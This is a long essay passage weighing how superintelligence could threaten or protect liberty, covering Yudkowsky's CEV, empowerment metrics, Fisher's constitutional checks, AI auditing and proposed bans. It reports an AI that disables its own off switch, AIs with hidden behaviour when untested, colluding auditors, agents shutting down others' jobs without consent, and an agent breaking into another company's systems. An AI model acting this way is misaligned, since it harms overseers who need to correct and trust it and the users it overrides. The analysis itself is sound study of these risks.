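Children are the hardest case, because their parents choose a community for them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, who might want to become pianists or astronauts. UniGov's compulsory class reflects Douglas's view. The parents could reply that a class presenting their faith as one option among many is a kind of indoctrination. A singleton would have to choose between these views for every child on Earth.

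Adults may also be unable to use their right to leave. Someone who grew up believing that people who leave go to hell can ask for the free ticket but probably won't. With advanced AI, a community could give each child a tutor far more persuasive than any preacher. UniGov would then have to police what the tutors taught or accept that hardly anybody would leave. It would also be hard to tell whether people stayed because they were happy or because their tutors had persuaded them to stay.

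Leaving can also be ruinously expensive. Hutterites, a Christian group, own everything in common. Some members of a Manitoba colony who were expelled after changing their religion asked for a share of its property, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1970 that they had no claim to any.

In his 2001 sketch of life under the Sysop, Yudkowsky imagined communities with their own rules running on one base system, like different programs on one computer, and an equal share of the solar system for everyone. Excluding the Sun, each person now alive would get about 3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, as much as an asteroid 60 kilometres across. Someone who owned that much could afford to leave almost any community.

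The Sysop would still have to decide whether people could give their shares away. If they could, a community might ask new members for their shares, and people who left would again have nothing. If they couldn't, the Sysop would be overriding owners' wishes about their own property. Libertarians disagree about what people can give up. Nozick thought a free system would even let a man sell himself into slavery, while Rothbard thought no such contract could bind anyone.

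Deciding what share to give new minds would also be difficult. If each one received a share, a person who made eight billion copies of themselves could claim half the solar system. If new minds received nothing, they would begin life dependent on whoever made them.

Yudkowsky also included a refuge for people who wanted to stay unenhanced. They might well need one, since much cleverer neighbours could talk them out of their property without using force or lying. The refuge would protect them from those neighbours, but they would rely on the Sysop even more than other people would.

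In all these designs, people can leave any community but never the singleton. A parent on one of Alexander's islands who objects to UniGov's class will find the same class on every other island. The islands do at least have an outside world, though Alexander calls it barbaric.

The right to leave a community would still be worth a lot. Families, employers and local officials interfere with most people far more often than any distant power does. A woman who can't travel without a male relative's permission would gain a great deal of freedom from a guaranteed way to leave, even if the same power governed every place she could go.

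### Rule by what people would want

Since nobody could escape the universal rules, it matters who writes them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) didn't trust programmers, or a vote of people as they are now, to write them. He imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition", meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B.

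Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where their wishes agreed, giving more weight to strong and consistent wishes. Its first job would be to find out what should replace it, which might be a constitution, a legislature, another AI or nothing at all.

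Christian Rovner, a reader who described himself as a pure libertarian, worried that the majority could overrule a minority even about the minority's own lives. Yudkowsky agreed that it could, and even thought it possible that a selfish majority would allow anyone to create and torture minds on their own computers. But he refused to write a list of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also argued that people can vote to move from a collective system to an individual one, but can never move in the other direction.

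He conceded that if libertarianism was correct, his design was wrong. The argument about getting back is also weaker than it looks, because a majority with power over a minority could vote to give up that power but might never want to.

Yudkowsky suggested several safeguards:

- The AI should find it harder to impose things than to prevent them. If people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but shouldn't fill everyone's life with them.
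- If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.
- A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no.
- The programmers could switch the AI off before the final launch but not steer it, and should get no more than about three attempts at a design.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the first safeguard within two days, according to the paper. He thought it might make the programmers' original design too hard to replace, so he left it for the AI to adopt later if people would want it. The Last Judge is also a doubtful protection. He pointed out that many people in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, including some of its best features. None of these safeguards gives the public a way to stop the AI once it is running.

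In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) doubted that people's wishes would agree at all. He argued that a prediction of what people might become covers many possible futures, and there may be no wish that holds in all of them. If the AI then shut itself down as planned, someone else could build a different one. Hibbard also criticised computing a "final" volition in advance and preferred a machine that kept interacting with people.

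The last criticism is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky presented CEV as a starting point and hoped that people would eventually vote directly. He also needed agreement only on a few emergency measures, which is much easier to get than agreement on everything. He had no good answer to the problem that an AI that fails safely by shutting down does nothing to stop the next one. Hibbard's preference for continued interaction also has an advantage for freedom, because it lets people change their answers, which they may never get to do if the machine relies on a prediction.

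### Berlin's warning

Berlin objected to this kind of reasoning in 1958. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to pass off the choices a man might make after becoming a different person as the choices he makes now. CEV is based on what people would choose under almost exactly that condition.

Yudkowsky saw the danger when humans reason this way. He wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI might go further, because it could predict Fred better and wouldn't have the human habit of meddling in people's lives for their own good. He also denied that CEV had any moral authority, so people who disagreed with it had no duty to change their minds. He therefore never claimed that an overruled person isn't really being coerced, the part of the argument Berlin feared most.

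He came closer to making that claim about humanity as a whole. He thought one advantage of CEV was that humanity would never hand over its destiny to an external god. This is true only if the wishes of people who don't exist yet, and may never exist, count as humanity's own decision. If they don't, a machine is overruling living people based on what hypothetical people would want.

The advice might be excellent, and Fred will probably be glad of his diamond, but he can check the advice afterwards by opening both boxes. People whom a superintelligence overruled for reasons they couldn't understand would have no such way to check its decision. Yudkowsky thought it might be right for the superintelligence not to answer anyone who disagreed with the result, because he feared that people who could consult their own volitions would stop thinking for themselves. That fear is reasonable, but the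 silence would leave people with a ruler that claims to act on their wishes and won't explain how.

### Making freedom the goal

Other researchers propose that an AI should keep as many options open to people as possible instead of guessing what they want. A common measure is empowerment, which expresses in bits how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Someone who can reliably choose among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment, so four outcomes give 2 bits and eight give 3.

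Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers in simple computer games to assist a "leader" whose goal they didn't know. One of their measures of the leader's choice is

EC = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

where P(s) is the probability that the leader will be in state s after a fixed number of steps. The result is high when the leader might end up in many different places.

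One helper learned to hold a door open, and in a game of tag a team of these helpers protected the leader better than helpers that received the same rewards as the leader. But in one maze, the leader wanted an apple at the back of a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go inside. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

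With a longer view, the formula still depends on what the leader actually does, so someone who attends the same church every week gets the same score as someone locked inside it. An AI powerful enough to change people's minds could raise the score by making them indecisive.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, ask instead what a person could achieve with different goals. In its simplest form, their measure is

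W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the chance that the person would achieve goal g if they had that goal. Squaring the chances favours options that people can rely on. The table applies both formulas to a person whose possible goals are to reach one of four rooms.

| Situation | Entropic choice (EC) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Four open doors, and the person picks one at random | 2 bits | 2 bits |
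| Four open doors, and the person always picks the same one | 0 | 2 bits |
| Three of the four doors locked | 0 | 0 |
| Two doors, each leading by a coin toss to one of two rooms, and the person picks at random | 2 bits | 0 |
| Four open doors, but an AI has talked the person out of ever wanting three of them | 0 | 2 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's measure correctly gives the regular churchgoer more power than the prisoner. But it gives the churchgoer and the person in the last row the same score, since both could use the other doors if they wanted to. It therefore can't detect the persuasive tutor who makes sure no child ever wants to leave.

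Counting options also treats trivial ones as equal to important ones. The philosopher Charles Taylor joked in 1979 that communist Albania, which had banned religion, might count as freer than Britain because it had fewer traffic lights. A person who can choose among 1,000 flavours of ice cream and decide whether to leave the country has 2,000 possible combinations, or about 11 bits. If an AI closed the border and offered 2,000 flavours, the score would stay the same.

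Giving one person more options can leave others with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one. They trained assistants to empower one user in small grid worlds where the user and a bystander had to get past boxes and walls. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up.

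An AI that served everybody would have to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine the scores as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. At ξ = 1, which they had suggested as an example in 2025, the AI could improve the total by cutting one person from two options to one if two other people went from two options to five. To rule out such a trade even if everyone else on Earth gained, ξ would have to be about 33. Nozick would probably object even then, because he thought of rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, rather than amounts to add up.

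Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI would also offer fewer options to people it thought worse at choosing. It would usually let people pause it but would probably disable any button that destroyed it, since losing its help forever would leave them with less power. It might mislead people about one another if this helped them coordinate, and it might gain more power for itself than it gave to them. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, so they want the AI to pursue it only moderately. A republican would say that people are unfree under a machine that decides which of its controls they can use, however many options it gives them.

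The forum post *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes that a superintelligence should maximise how free people feel. It admits that drugs or brain implants might produce the feeling more easily than freedom would, and answers that the AI must never lie when people ask about them. That rule wouldn't help someone who had no reason to ask. The post also holds that people feel restricted only when something stops them from doing what they want. Berlin had already objected that, on this view, a person can become free by giving up their desires.

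### Deciding nothing important

A person could have every option that these measures count and still have little influence over what happens in the world. The standard example is the Culture, a civilisation in novels that Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Its people have no money, hardly any laws and almost no illness. They can change sex, live for centuries, vote on public questions and leave whenever they like. Artificial Minds, vastly more intelligent than people, run every part of society that needs managing.

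The Culture interferes less with its members than almost any other imaginary society. When its citizens voted to go to war, those who disagreed broke away and formed their own society. The Culture isn't a singleton, though, because the galaxy contains other civilisations.

But in *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails the Culture's best game player, Gurgeh, into a mission to a distant empire. He eventually learns that the Culture's machines used him to bring the empire down, but he never learns that the blackmailer was working for them. Gurgeh has nearly every liberty a person could want, yet machines plan the most important thing he does.

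Yudkowsky wrote about the problem in a series of essays on "fun theory" in late 2008 and early 2009. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he complained that the Minds are the main characters of the Culture's history, which would hardly change if the people vanished from it. He thought that living beside superior beings could make human lives less meaningful even if they were kind, so he preferred a superintelligence that wasn't a person and worked more like a law of nature.

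One could reply that most people have never shaped history. An ordinary voter today has almost no influence on whether their country goes to war. But people make choices that matter to someone, for instance when they raise a child or nurse a sick parent, and others often depend on them to do it well. If a machine could do all of this better, people could still do it, but nobody would need them to. Humanity as a whole would lose more, because humans now make all the important decisions about the future, even though each person's part in them is tiny.

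In *Free to Optimize*, another essay in the series, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should improve the rules people live under without managing their lives. His earlier CEV paper similarly proposed a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, as dependable as nature but less cruel. People would succeed or fail by their own efforts within those rules.

This seems better than the Culture, though it leaves a hard choice about how bad failures should be allowed to get. If the superintelligence always stepped in before anything terrible happened, the stakes would be low, and people would know it. If it didn't, some people would die of mistakes it could easily have prevented. A libertarian might accept those deaths when adults took the risk for themselves, but it is harder to accept a child's death from a parent's mistake.

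Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects the whole idea of machines looking after people. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he discusses a suggestion that Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, offered as one possibility: AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Barak likens this to a parent rewarding children, or to a benevolent dictator. It would also leave people less free than in the Culture, where nobody has to earn an income by pleasing the Minds.

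Barak accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people and that its risks are real. But governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, as the United States did when it hunted for Soviet spies in the 1950s, and he thinks an attempt to remove every risk would fail and people would lose their liberty. He wants no company, government or machine to have a monopoly on intelligence, and he doubts that a centralised system would ever lead to a decentralised one. If he is right about that, people who accept a singleton for the sake of safety shouldn't expect to regain control of their decisions.

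## Dividing power among many people and many AIs

Barak is one of many liberals, libertarians and anarchists who oppose any singleton. They disagree about how to keep power divided. Some would give every person their own AI, and others would rely on rival AIs, better defences, popular resistance or new constitutional checks.

### An AI for every person

The Extropians called their social ideal spontaneous order, meaning order that grows out of people's separate decisions without a planner, as a language or a market does. In the 1995 version of *The Extropian Principles*, the philosopher Max More expected society to move beyond democracy to a "polycentric system of distributed power" coordinated by markets. It would improve by trial and error as many groups tried different solutions at once. By the 1998 version, he had replaced spontaneous order with "open society" and "self-direction". He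 no longer tied Extropians to one economic system, and he accepted even strict hierarchies as long as members could leave.

OpenAI began with a similar hope. In its founding announcement in December 2015, it said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that as many people as possible should share in it. Sam Altman, a co-founder, thought this would also be safe. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* quotes his prediction that many AIs would "work to stop the occasional bad actors", much as most people together keep criminals in check. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with plans to direct superintelligence centrally and leave people living on handouts. He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models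 it released openly.

So far, the companies have kept final authority over how their models behave. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what OpenAI and the developers allow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which neither developers nor users can override.

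OpenAI gives a liberal reason for having models follow instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to obey only when they thought society would benefit, the company would be judging morality for everyone. *Collective alignment* (2025) adds that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world for their views and changed the Spec in some places where they disagreed with it, but the company kept control over which changes to make.

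A republican would say that OpenAI has a master's power over its users, even if it treats them generously. Their main protection is that they can switch to another company, and this might not last. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that leaving will become harder if the companies that dominate search, communication and shopping also control people's AI agents. They want "agent advocates" controlled by users instead. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, along with open technical standards and market regulation.

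The web browser is a precedent. The internet engineer Mark Nottingham points out in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* that a browser lets people visit a website without giving the site's owner unrestricted access to their computer. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since most people now use a browser made by Google or Apple.

### AIs that watch one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that ordinary people can't stop the powerful from watching them but can insist on watching the powerful in return, which he calls reciprocal accountability. In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, he extended the idea to AIs. Each AI would have a registered identity and would earn rewards for exposing others that misbehaved, so the system wouldn't depend on any of them being good.

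Peterson, Miller and Duettmann think Brin's approach could restrain abuses but would destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to humans until someone crosses a threshold agreed in advance. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something similar with a program called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections. Evidently such a monitor can be built, but a frightened government can remove the safeguards and keep the surveillance.

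The wider proposal starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that make requests of one another. Nobody chose its goals, but most of these dealings are voluntary and so tend to leave the participants better off. Peterson and her co-authors would add many separate advanced AIs to this network, serving different owners. They argue that anyone who could give a single AI the right goal could instead spread its abilities widely and prevent it from taking over. But a developer might be able to give its own AI the right goal without being able to restrain anyone else's.

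Some proposals for dividing power rely on secure computing to stop AIs from robbing people or each other. In capability-based security, a program receives only the permissions it needs, so someone who hijacks a calendar app can't use it to empty a bank account. Engineers have also proved mathematically that seL4, a small operating-system core, enforces its security rules. This proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, provided that the hardware works as the proof assumes.

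The obstacles are largely commercial. Peterson and her co-authors think few firms will adopt a security measure that slows their software by even 3%, and they estimate that hardware anyone could check for hidden trapdoors would run at least ten times slower. In a later book, *Gaming the Future*, they argue for voluntary cooperation among humans and AIs.

### A population too unruly to rule

William Gillis would rather ask how people could resist a superintelligence than how they could control one. In his review of *Superintelligence*, he argues that taking over the world requires secrecy, because everyone else would attack if they found out. He therefore wants the culture of openness he favors to include "tripwires", severe sanctions on anyone who seems to be heading for uncontested power. Even weak tripwires might force a growing intelligence to deal with other minds while they caught up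 with it.

If the tripwires failed, he would want humanity as a whole to be so troublesome that a superintelligence couldn't risk a fight. He points out that people still run from wasps and ants still cover the planet.

The comparison with ants gives more reason to expect survival than freedom, because ants have survived alongside humans but have no say when humans pave over their nests. The tripwires are more promising, but someone has to impose the severe sanctions. Gillis wants this done without governments, and a loose network of volunteers would struggle to impose them on a company with its own guards and data centres.

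He also objects to the whole project of controlling AI, because "the means to enslave an AI are inevitably means to enslave humans and posthumans". For example, the surest way to keep a captive AI from talking its guards into releasing it would be to alter the guards so that they could never change their minds, and whoever could do that to guards could do it to anybody.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because developers change a model's behaviour by adjusting the numbers inside it, and nobody can yet do that to a brain. But obedient AIs are already a means of controlling people, as the danger of AI-enabled coups shows. Giving people obedient AIs extends their individual wills, as OpenAI's founders hoped, but it would also extend the wills of would-be dictators.

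### Checks written into law

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, tries to deal with exactly this danger by updating the American separation of powers:

- Congress would have AIs as strong as the president's, with the same total computing power.
- Congress's AIs would see everything that went into and came out of the executive's AIs, and Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing.
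- Government AIs would have to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers must.
- Several independently built AIs would audit one another's training, and would forget whatever they saw if they found nothing wrong.
- Every citizen would have a permanent share of computing power that they couldn't sell or give away.

The audits would have to begin while humans still do much of the work of building AI. If people wait until machines do all of it, they will have no trusted AI to check the next one.

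Fisher illustrates the scheme with a story set in 2030. A president orders the FBI's AI to build a case against his opponents, and it refuses. He then proposes to replace it with a new AI that North Korea has secretly built to ignore its ethical limits when nobody is testing it. A North Korean cyberattack uses up the computing power that Congress needs to inspect the new AI properly. The plot fails because a million citizens pool their shares of computing power and find the hidden behaviour.

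The plan's best feature is that if one check fails, the others can still work. The power to stop payments is its weakest part, because a president with an army of loyal machines could seize the data centres. The plan therefore relies heavily on someone having already built the machines to refuse illegal orders when the crisis comes.

The economist Samuel Hammond wants a "constrained AI Leviathan", a government that uses AI to keep order but stays within limits. He uses the term in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, which mainly describes what he expects if governments adapt too slowly. In his scenario, private companies take over security, as they have in many airports. By the 2040s, Americans who can't afford private guards rarely leave their walled company towns, which scan every visitor. The scenario ends with engineers in a wealthy free city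 about to switch on a superintelligence, with no one left who could stop them. If Hammond is right, weakening the state may also lead to a singleton.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side, by improving surveillance or by giving private groups more power than the government. It recommends technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and regulation that can adapt. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly says democracies stay in the corridor through courts, independent regulators and competitive markets.

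But superintelligence might close the corridor. A state that could stop any private superintelligence would need to be stronger than all of them, and would then have most of the features of a singleton.

### If attack beats defence

Each of these plans is vulnerable if a single attacker can defeat everyone else, as in Yudkowsky's argument about one aggressor among many. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make such an attack less likely to succeed. His programme, "d/acc", would speed up technologies that are both defensive and decentralised, so that people can protect themselves without a central protector. *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) discusses protection against pandemics, cyberattacks and misinformation, among other dangers.

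Epidemics show how this could work. If each infected person would normally infect three others, but filtered air, masks and quick tests prevent 70% of infections, each case leads to only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. This works without anyone identifying the attacker or monitoring every laboratory, and even if some people ignore the precautions. But an attacker who can design the virus will aim to make it more infectious. If each case would otherwise infect ten people, the same measures still leave three new cases for each old one, and the virus keeps spreading.

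As a last resort, in case defence doesn't win in time, Buterin suggests a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. Each signature would work for all chips or none, so nobody could exempt their own. Control would be centralised, but handing it over would be much safer than handing over an army, because it could only be used to stop all the chips at once.

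Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose something closer to a singleton than their language suggests. To defend against weapons built from individual molecules, they want an "active shield", a network of machines that watch for attacks and watch one another. The network would take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. They write that it would create an "effective monopoly of force", but that it would belong to nobody and enforce only voluntary dealings. This is close to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, which is a singleton even though it has no ruler.

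Getting there would also be dangerous. Engineers could design the shield long before anyone could build it, and everyone would be better off if all countries switched it on together. But the fear Hobbes described would return, because any country might strike first to stop another from building the machines alone. Peterson and her co-authors say they see no simple answer.

Fisher's plan helps less here. It would give citizens open-source AI too weak to build weapons of mass destruction or break into secure systems, so somebody would have to decide how strong the AI may be and stop people from strengthening it.

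### If the AIs that check each other collude

AIs might jointly restrain a dangerous one, much as hunter-gatherers gang up on a bully. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) calls such an alliance an "AI Leviathan" and considers it perhaps the best defence against individual selfish AIs. It also warns that the members might collude. An alliance strong enough to restrain any AI could presumably restrain people too.

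Even simple programs can collude. The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. When one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it by temporarily cutting theirs.

Eric Drexler has argued that collusion becomes much harder as the number and variety of AIs grow, because each conspirator has to trust all the others not to talk. Suppose five AIs audit a government and each has a 50% chance of reporting a plot. The chance that none reports it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if their decisions are independent, but 50% if all five are copies of one model and make the same decision.

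This makes it more important that the AIs be built independently, as Fisher demands, than that there be many of them. Today's leading models come from separate companies but are trained on much the same human writing, so they are probably only partly independent. Brin's rewards for informers would help, though an AI that expected to share in a successful takeover might turn down any reward people could offer.

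### What happens when everyone has an agent

Current AI agents have more trouble cooperating than conspiring. Alex Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents that faithfully represent people and negotiate deals cheaply on their behalf. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something like this with five leading models in 77 situations where several users needed the same limited resource. It compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives average results for one of the models, Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, as the percentage of patients successfully placed.

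| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent in groups of four and eight |
| Merging software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In the teams, the user's agent almost always passed the request to the agent placing the order, but that second agent often finished ordering before reading the message.

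Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. In the budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial. Trials with such interference usually scored higher than trials of the same situation without it, so respecting other people's work could lower the group's total.

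The remedies for these failures give only mixed support for a central authority. Appointing a leader helped greatly with the computing budget. In the group orders, reserving the final step for a leader made almost no difference, while software that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts. At the clinic, the solution was to give every agent better instructions. Often, then, the agents needed common rules more than a leader, as Hayek would have expected. Somebody still had to write those rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems which arise on their own may have neither rules nor a leader.

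A libertarian could also object that the budget task had no market. No user owned a share of the budget that their agent could sell, so agents had no prices to help them judge whose job was most urgent. The researchers also set the value of each job themselves, and a single agent could raise the total value by sacrificing one user's jobs to another's. An experiment with tradable shares would be a fairer test of spontaneous order.

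### Whether scale would restore a monopoly

If one coordinated system gets more out of the same resources than many separate agents do, its owner will tend to grow faster than everyone else. AI has other economies of scale. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but each extra copy is cheap, so the company with the most customers can spread the training cost across more of them.

Suppose a leader has 1.5 times as much computing power as its nearest rival and doubles it every year, while the rival's grows by 80% a year. After ten years the leader has 1.5 × (2/1.8)¹⁰, or about 4.3 times as much as the rival. No one has cheated or used force, so most libertarians would have no ground for objecting until the leader began to give orders.

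Open release works against this, because rivals can start from what others have already built. As of late 2026, the best downloadable models are only months behind the best commercial ones, which is good evidence that know-how still spreads quickly. But the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, and an intelligence explosion would make a gap of a few months matter much more.

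A free copy of a superintelligence would also be of little use to someone who couldn't afford to run it. Fisher proposes to solve this by guaranteeing everyone a share of computing power, and to supply the energy by covering the Moon in solar panels. These could collect about 10 million gigawatts, more than a megawatt for each person on Earth. Fisher wants to share this wealth with everybody, but also calls the Moon a potentially "decisive high ground for the free world". Whoever held the Moon would have something very like a decisive strategic advantage, and everyone else would get their share only as long as the holder was willing to keep sharing.

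### Whether people would control their own AIs

Even if everyone had an AI and the computing power to run it, they might not control it. At the end of Fisher's story, a million Americans ask their personal AIs whether the citizens' findings are true, and the AIs answer that they appear to be. Most of these people could not check the answer. If their AIs were all copies of one popular open model, a million matching answers would be little more evidence than one, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

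Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that they once said they liked predictable hours, but it should make this assumption visible and let them correct it. This standard lets a person supervise an assistant while the assumptions are few and easy to understand. A superintelligence managing someone's money, health and friendships might make thousands of assumptions a day, and the person would have to trust it or give up most of its help.

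The companies also don't fully control what they sell. When OpenAI updated the Spec, it said its current models don't fully meet it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that during an earlier test, one of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Even if AIs were perfectly faithful, rulers would no longer need people, a danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes for modern states. Dividing power among a thousand AI-run companies and governments wouldn't make rulers need people again. There would be no singleton, and people could try to leave one ruler for another, but someone with nothing to offer might find that no ruler would take them in.

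Peterson, Miller and Duettmann therefore want people to own something valuable before their skills lose their market value. They borrow Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", when everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of it would stay in trust at first so that nobody could lose a fortune through early mistakes. People with capital could live on its returns and keep some bargaining power. But the shares would be worthless if a stronger neighbour could take them, and Drexler relied on active shields to prevent that. Everyone would become an independent owner, but the monopoly of force would remain to guarantee their property.

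## Whether preventing superintelligence would itself concentrate power

If even the plans for dividing superintelligence leave somebody with a monopoly of force, the safest course for freedom may be not to build superintelligence at all. People who dislike concentrated power disagree about this. Some think a ban would need so much policing that it would create the kind of power it was meant to prevent. Others think building a superintelligence is an attack on everyone else's liberty, so stopping it is self-defence.

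### Thiel's one-world state

Peter Thiel, an investor long active in libertarian causes, argued against a ban in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. He said people's default answer to every danger to humanity is world government, and that they should also fear a "one-world totalitarian state". He expected such a government to control all computers and "log every single keystroke" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

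Thiel also gave the argument a religious form. Stories about the Antichrist, a tyrant who rules the world shortly before its end, never explained very well how one man could take over. Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would talk about Armageddon until frightened people gave him power in return for peace and safety. Douthat replied, awkwardly for Thiel, that such a tyrant might well use the surveillance technology of Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, but this doesn't answer Thiel's argument.

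The policing a ban needs depends on how many people could break it. Suppose that training a superintelligence today would take a million of Nvidia's H100 chips for most of a year. Nobody could hide a project of that size, and inspectors could enforce a ban by visiting data centres and chip factories. But if better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed by two-thirds every year, the same training would take about 4,100 chips after five years and 17 after ten, few enough to fit in a basement. The world would then be close to the one in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and enforcing the ban could plausibly require surveillance as intrusive as logging keystrokes.

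A ban would probably slow this progress, since much of it comes from the companies the ban would stop. To slow it further, governments would have to restrict research into algorithms, which would mean restricting what people may publish. In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Supporters of one program, PGP, avoided the rules by printing its code in a book and scanning the pages abroad.

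Thiel's objection is therefore weak against a ban that lasts a few years and much stronger against a permanent one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a permanent ban in the US Congress in September 2026. Their announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Act would:

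- forbid anyone to develop or deploy such a system;
- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules and a way to review models;
- have the department monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty";
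- commit the United States to seek agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere else.

According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would ban AI that companies already use. The bill outlaws superintelligence and any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to it. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would also prohibit possessing or funding such a system, with criminal penalties for reckless as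 well as deliberate violations.

These criticisms concern the rule of law and don't show that a ban needs a world government. They still bear on the concentration of power, because if a whole industry is breaking the law on the day it takes effect, officials decide whom to prosecute. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* raises a similar worry about politics, since one department would decide which advanced systems may go ahead.

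The sponsors could reply that they want to outlaw some of today's AI. Casar said the bill would immediately stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans. The sponsors could also define the traits more carefully, but only up to a point, because nobody knows exactly which abilities lead to superintelligence. A precise rule, such as a limit on computing, is easy to get round as algorithms improve, while a vague rule covers more systems but leaves more to the judgement of officials.

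The bill's reach abroad is a harder problem. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the ban might only change who gained a decisive strategic advantage. If the ban covered everyone, somebody would have to be able to enforce it against a great power. Thiel would object to such an enforcer, but Americans who fear rule from Beijing have at least as much reason to object to the United States stopping alone.

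### Amodei's speed limit

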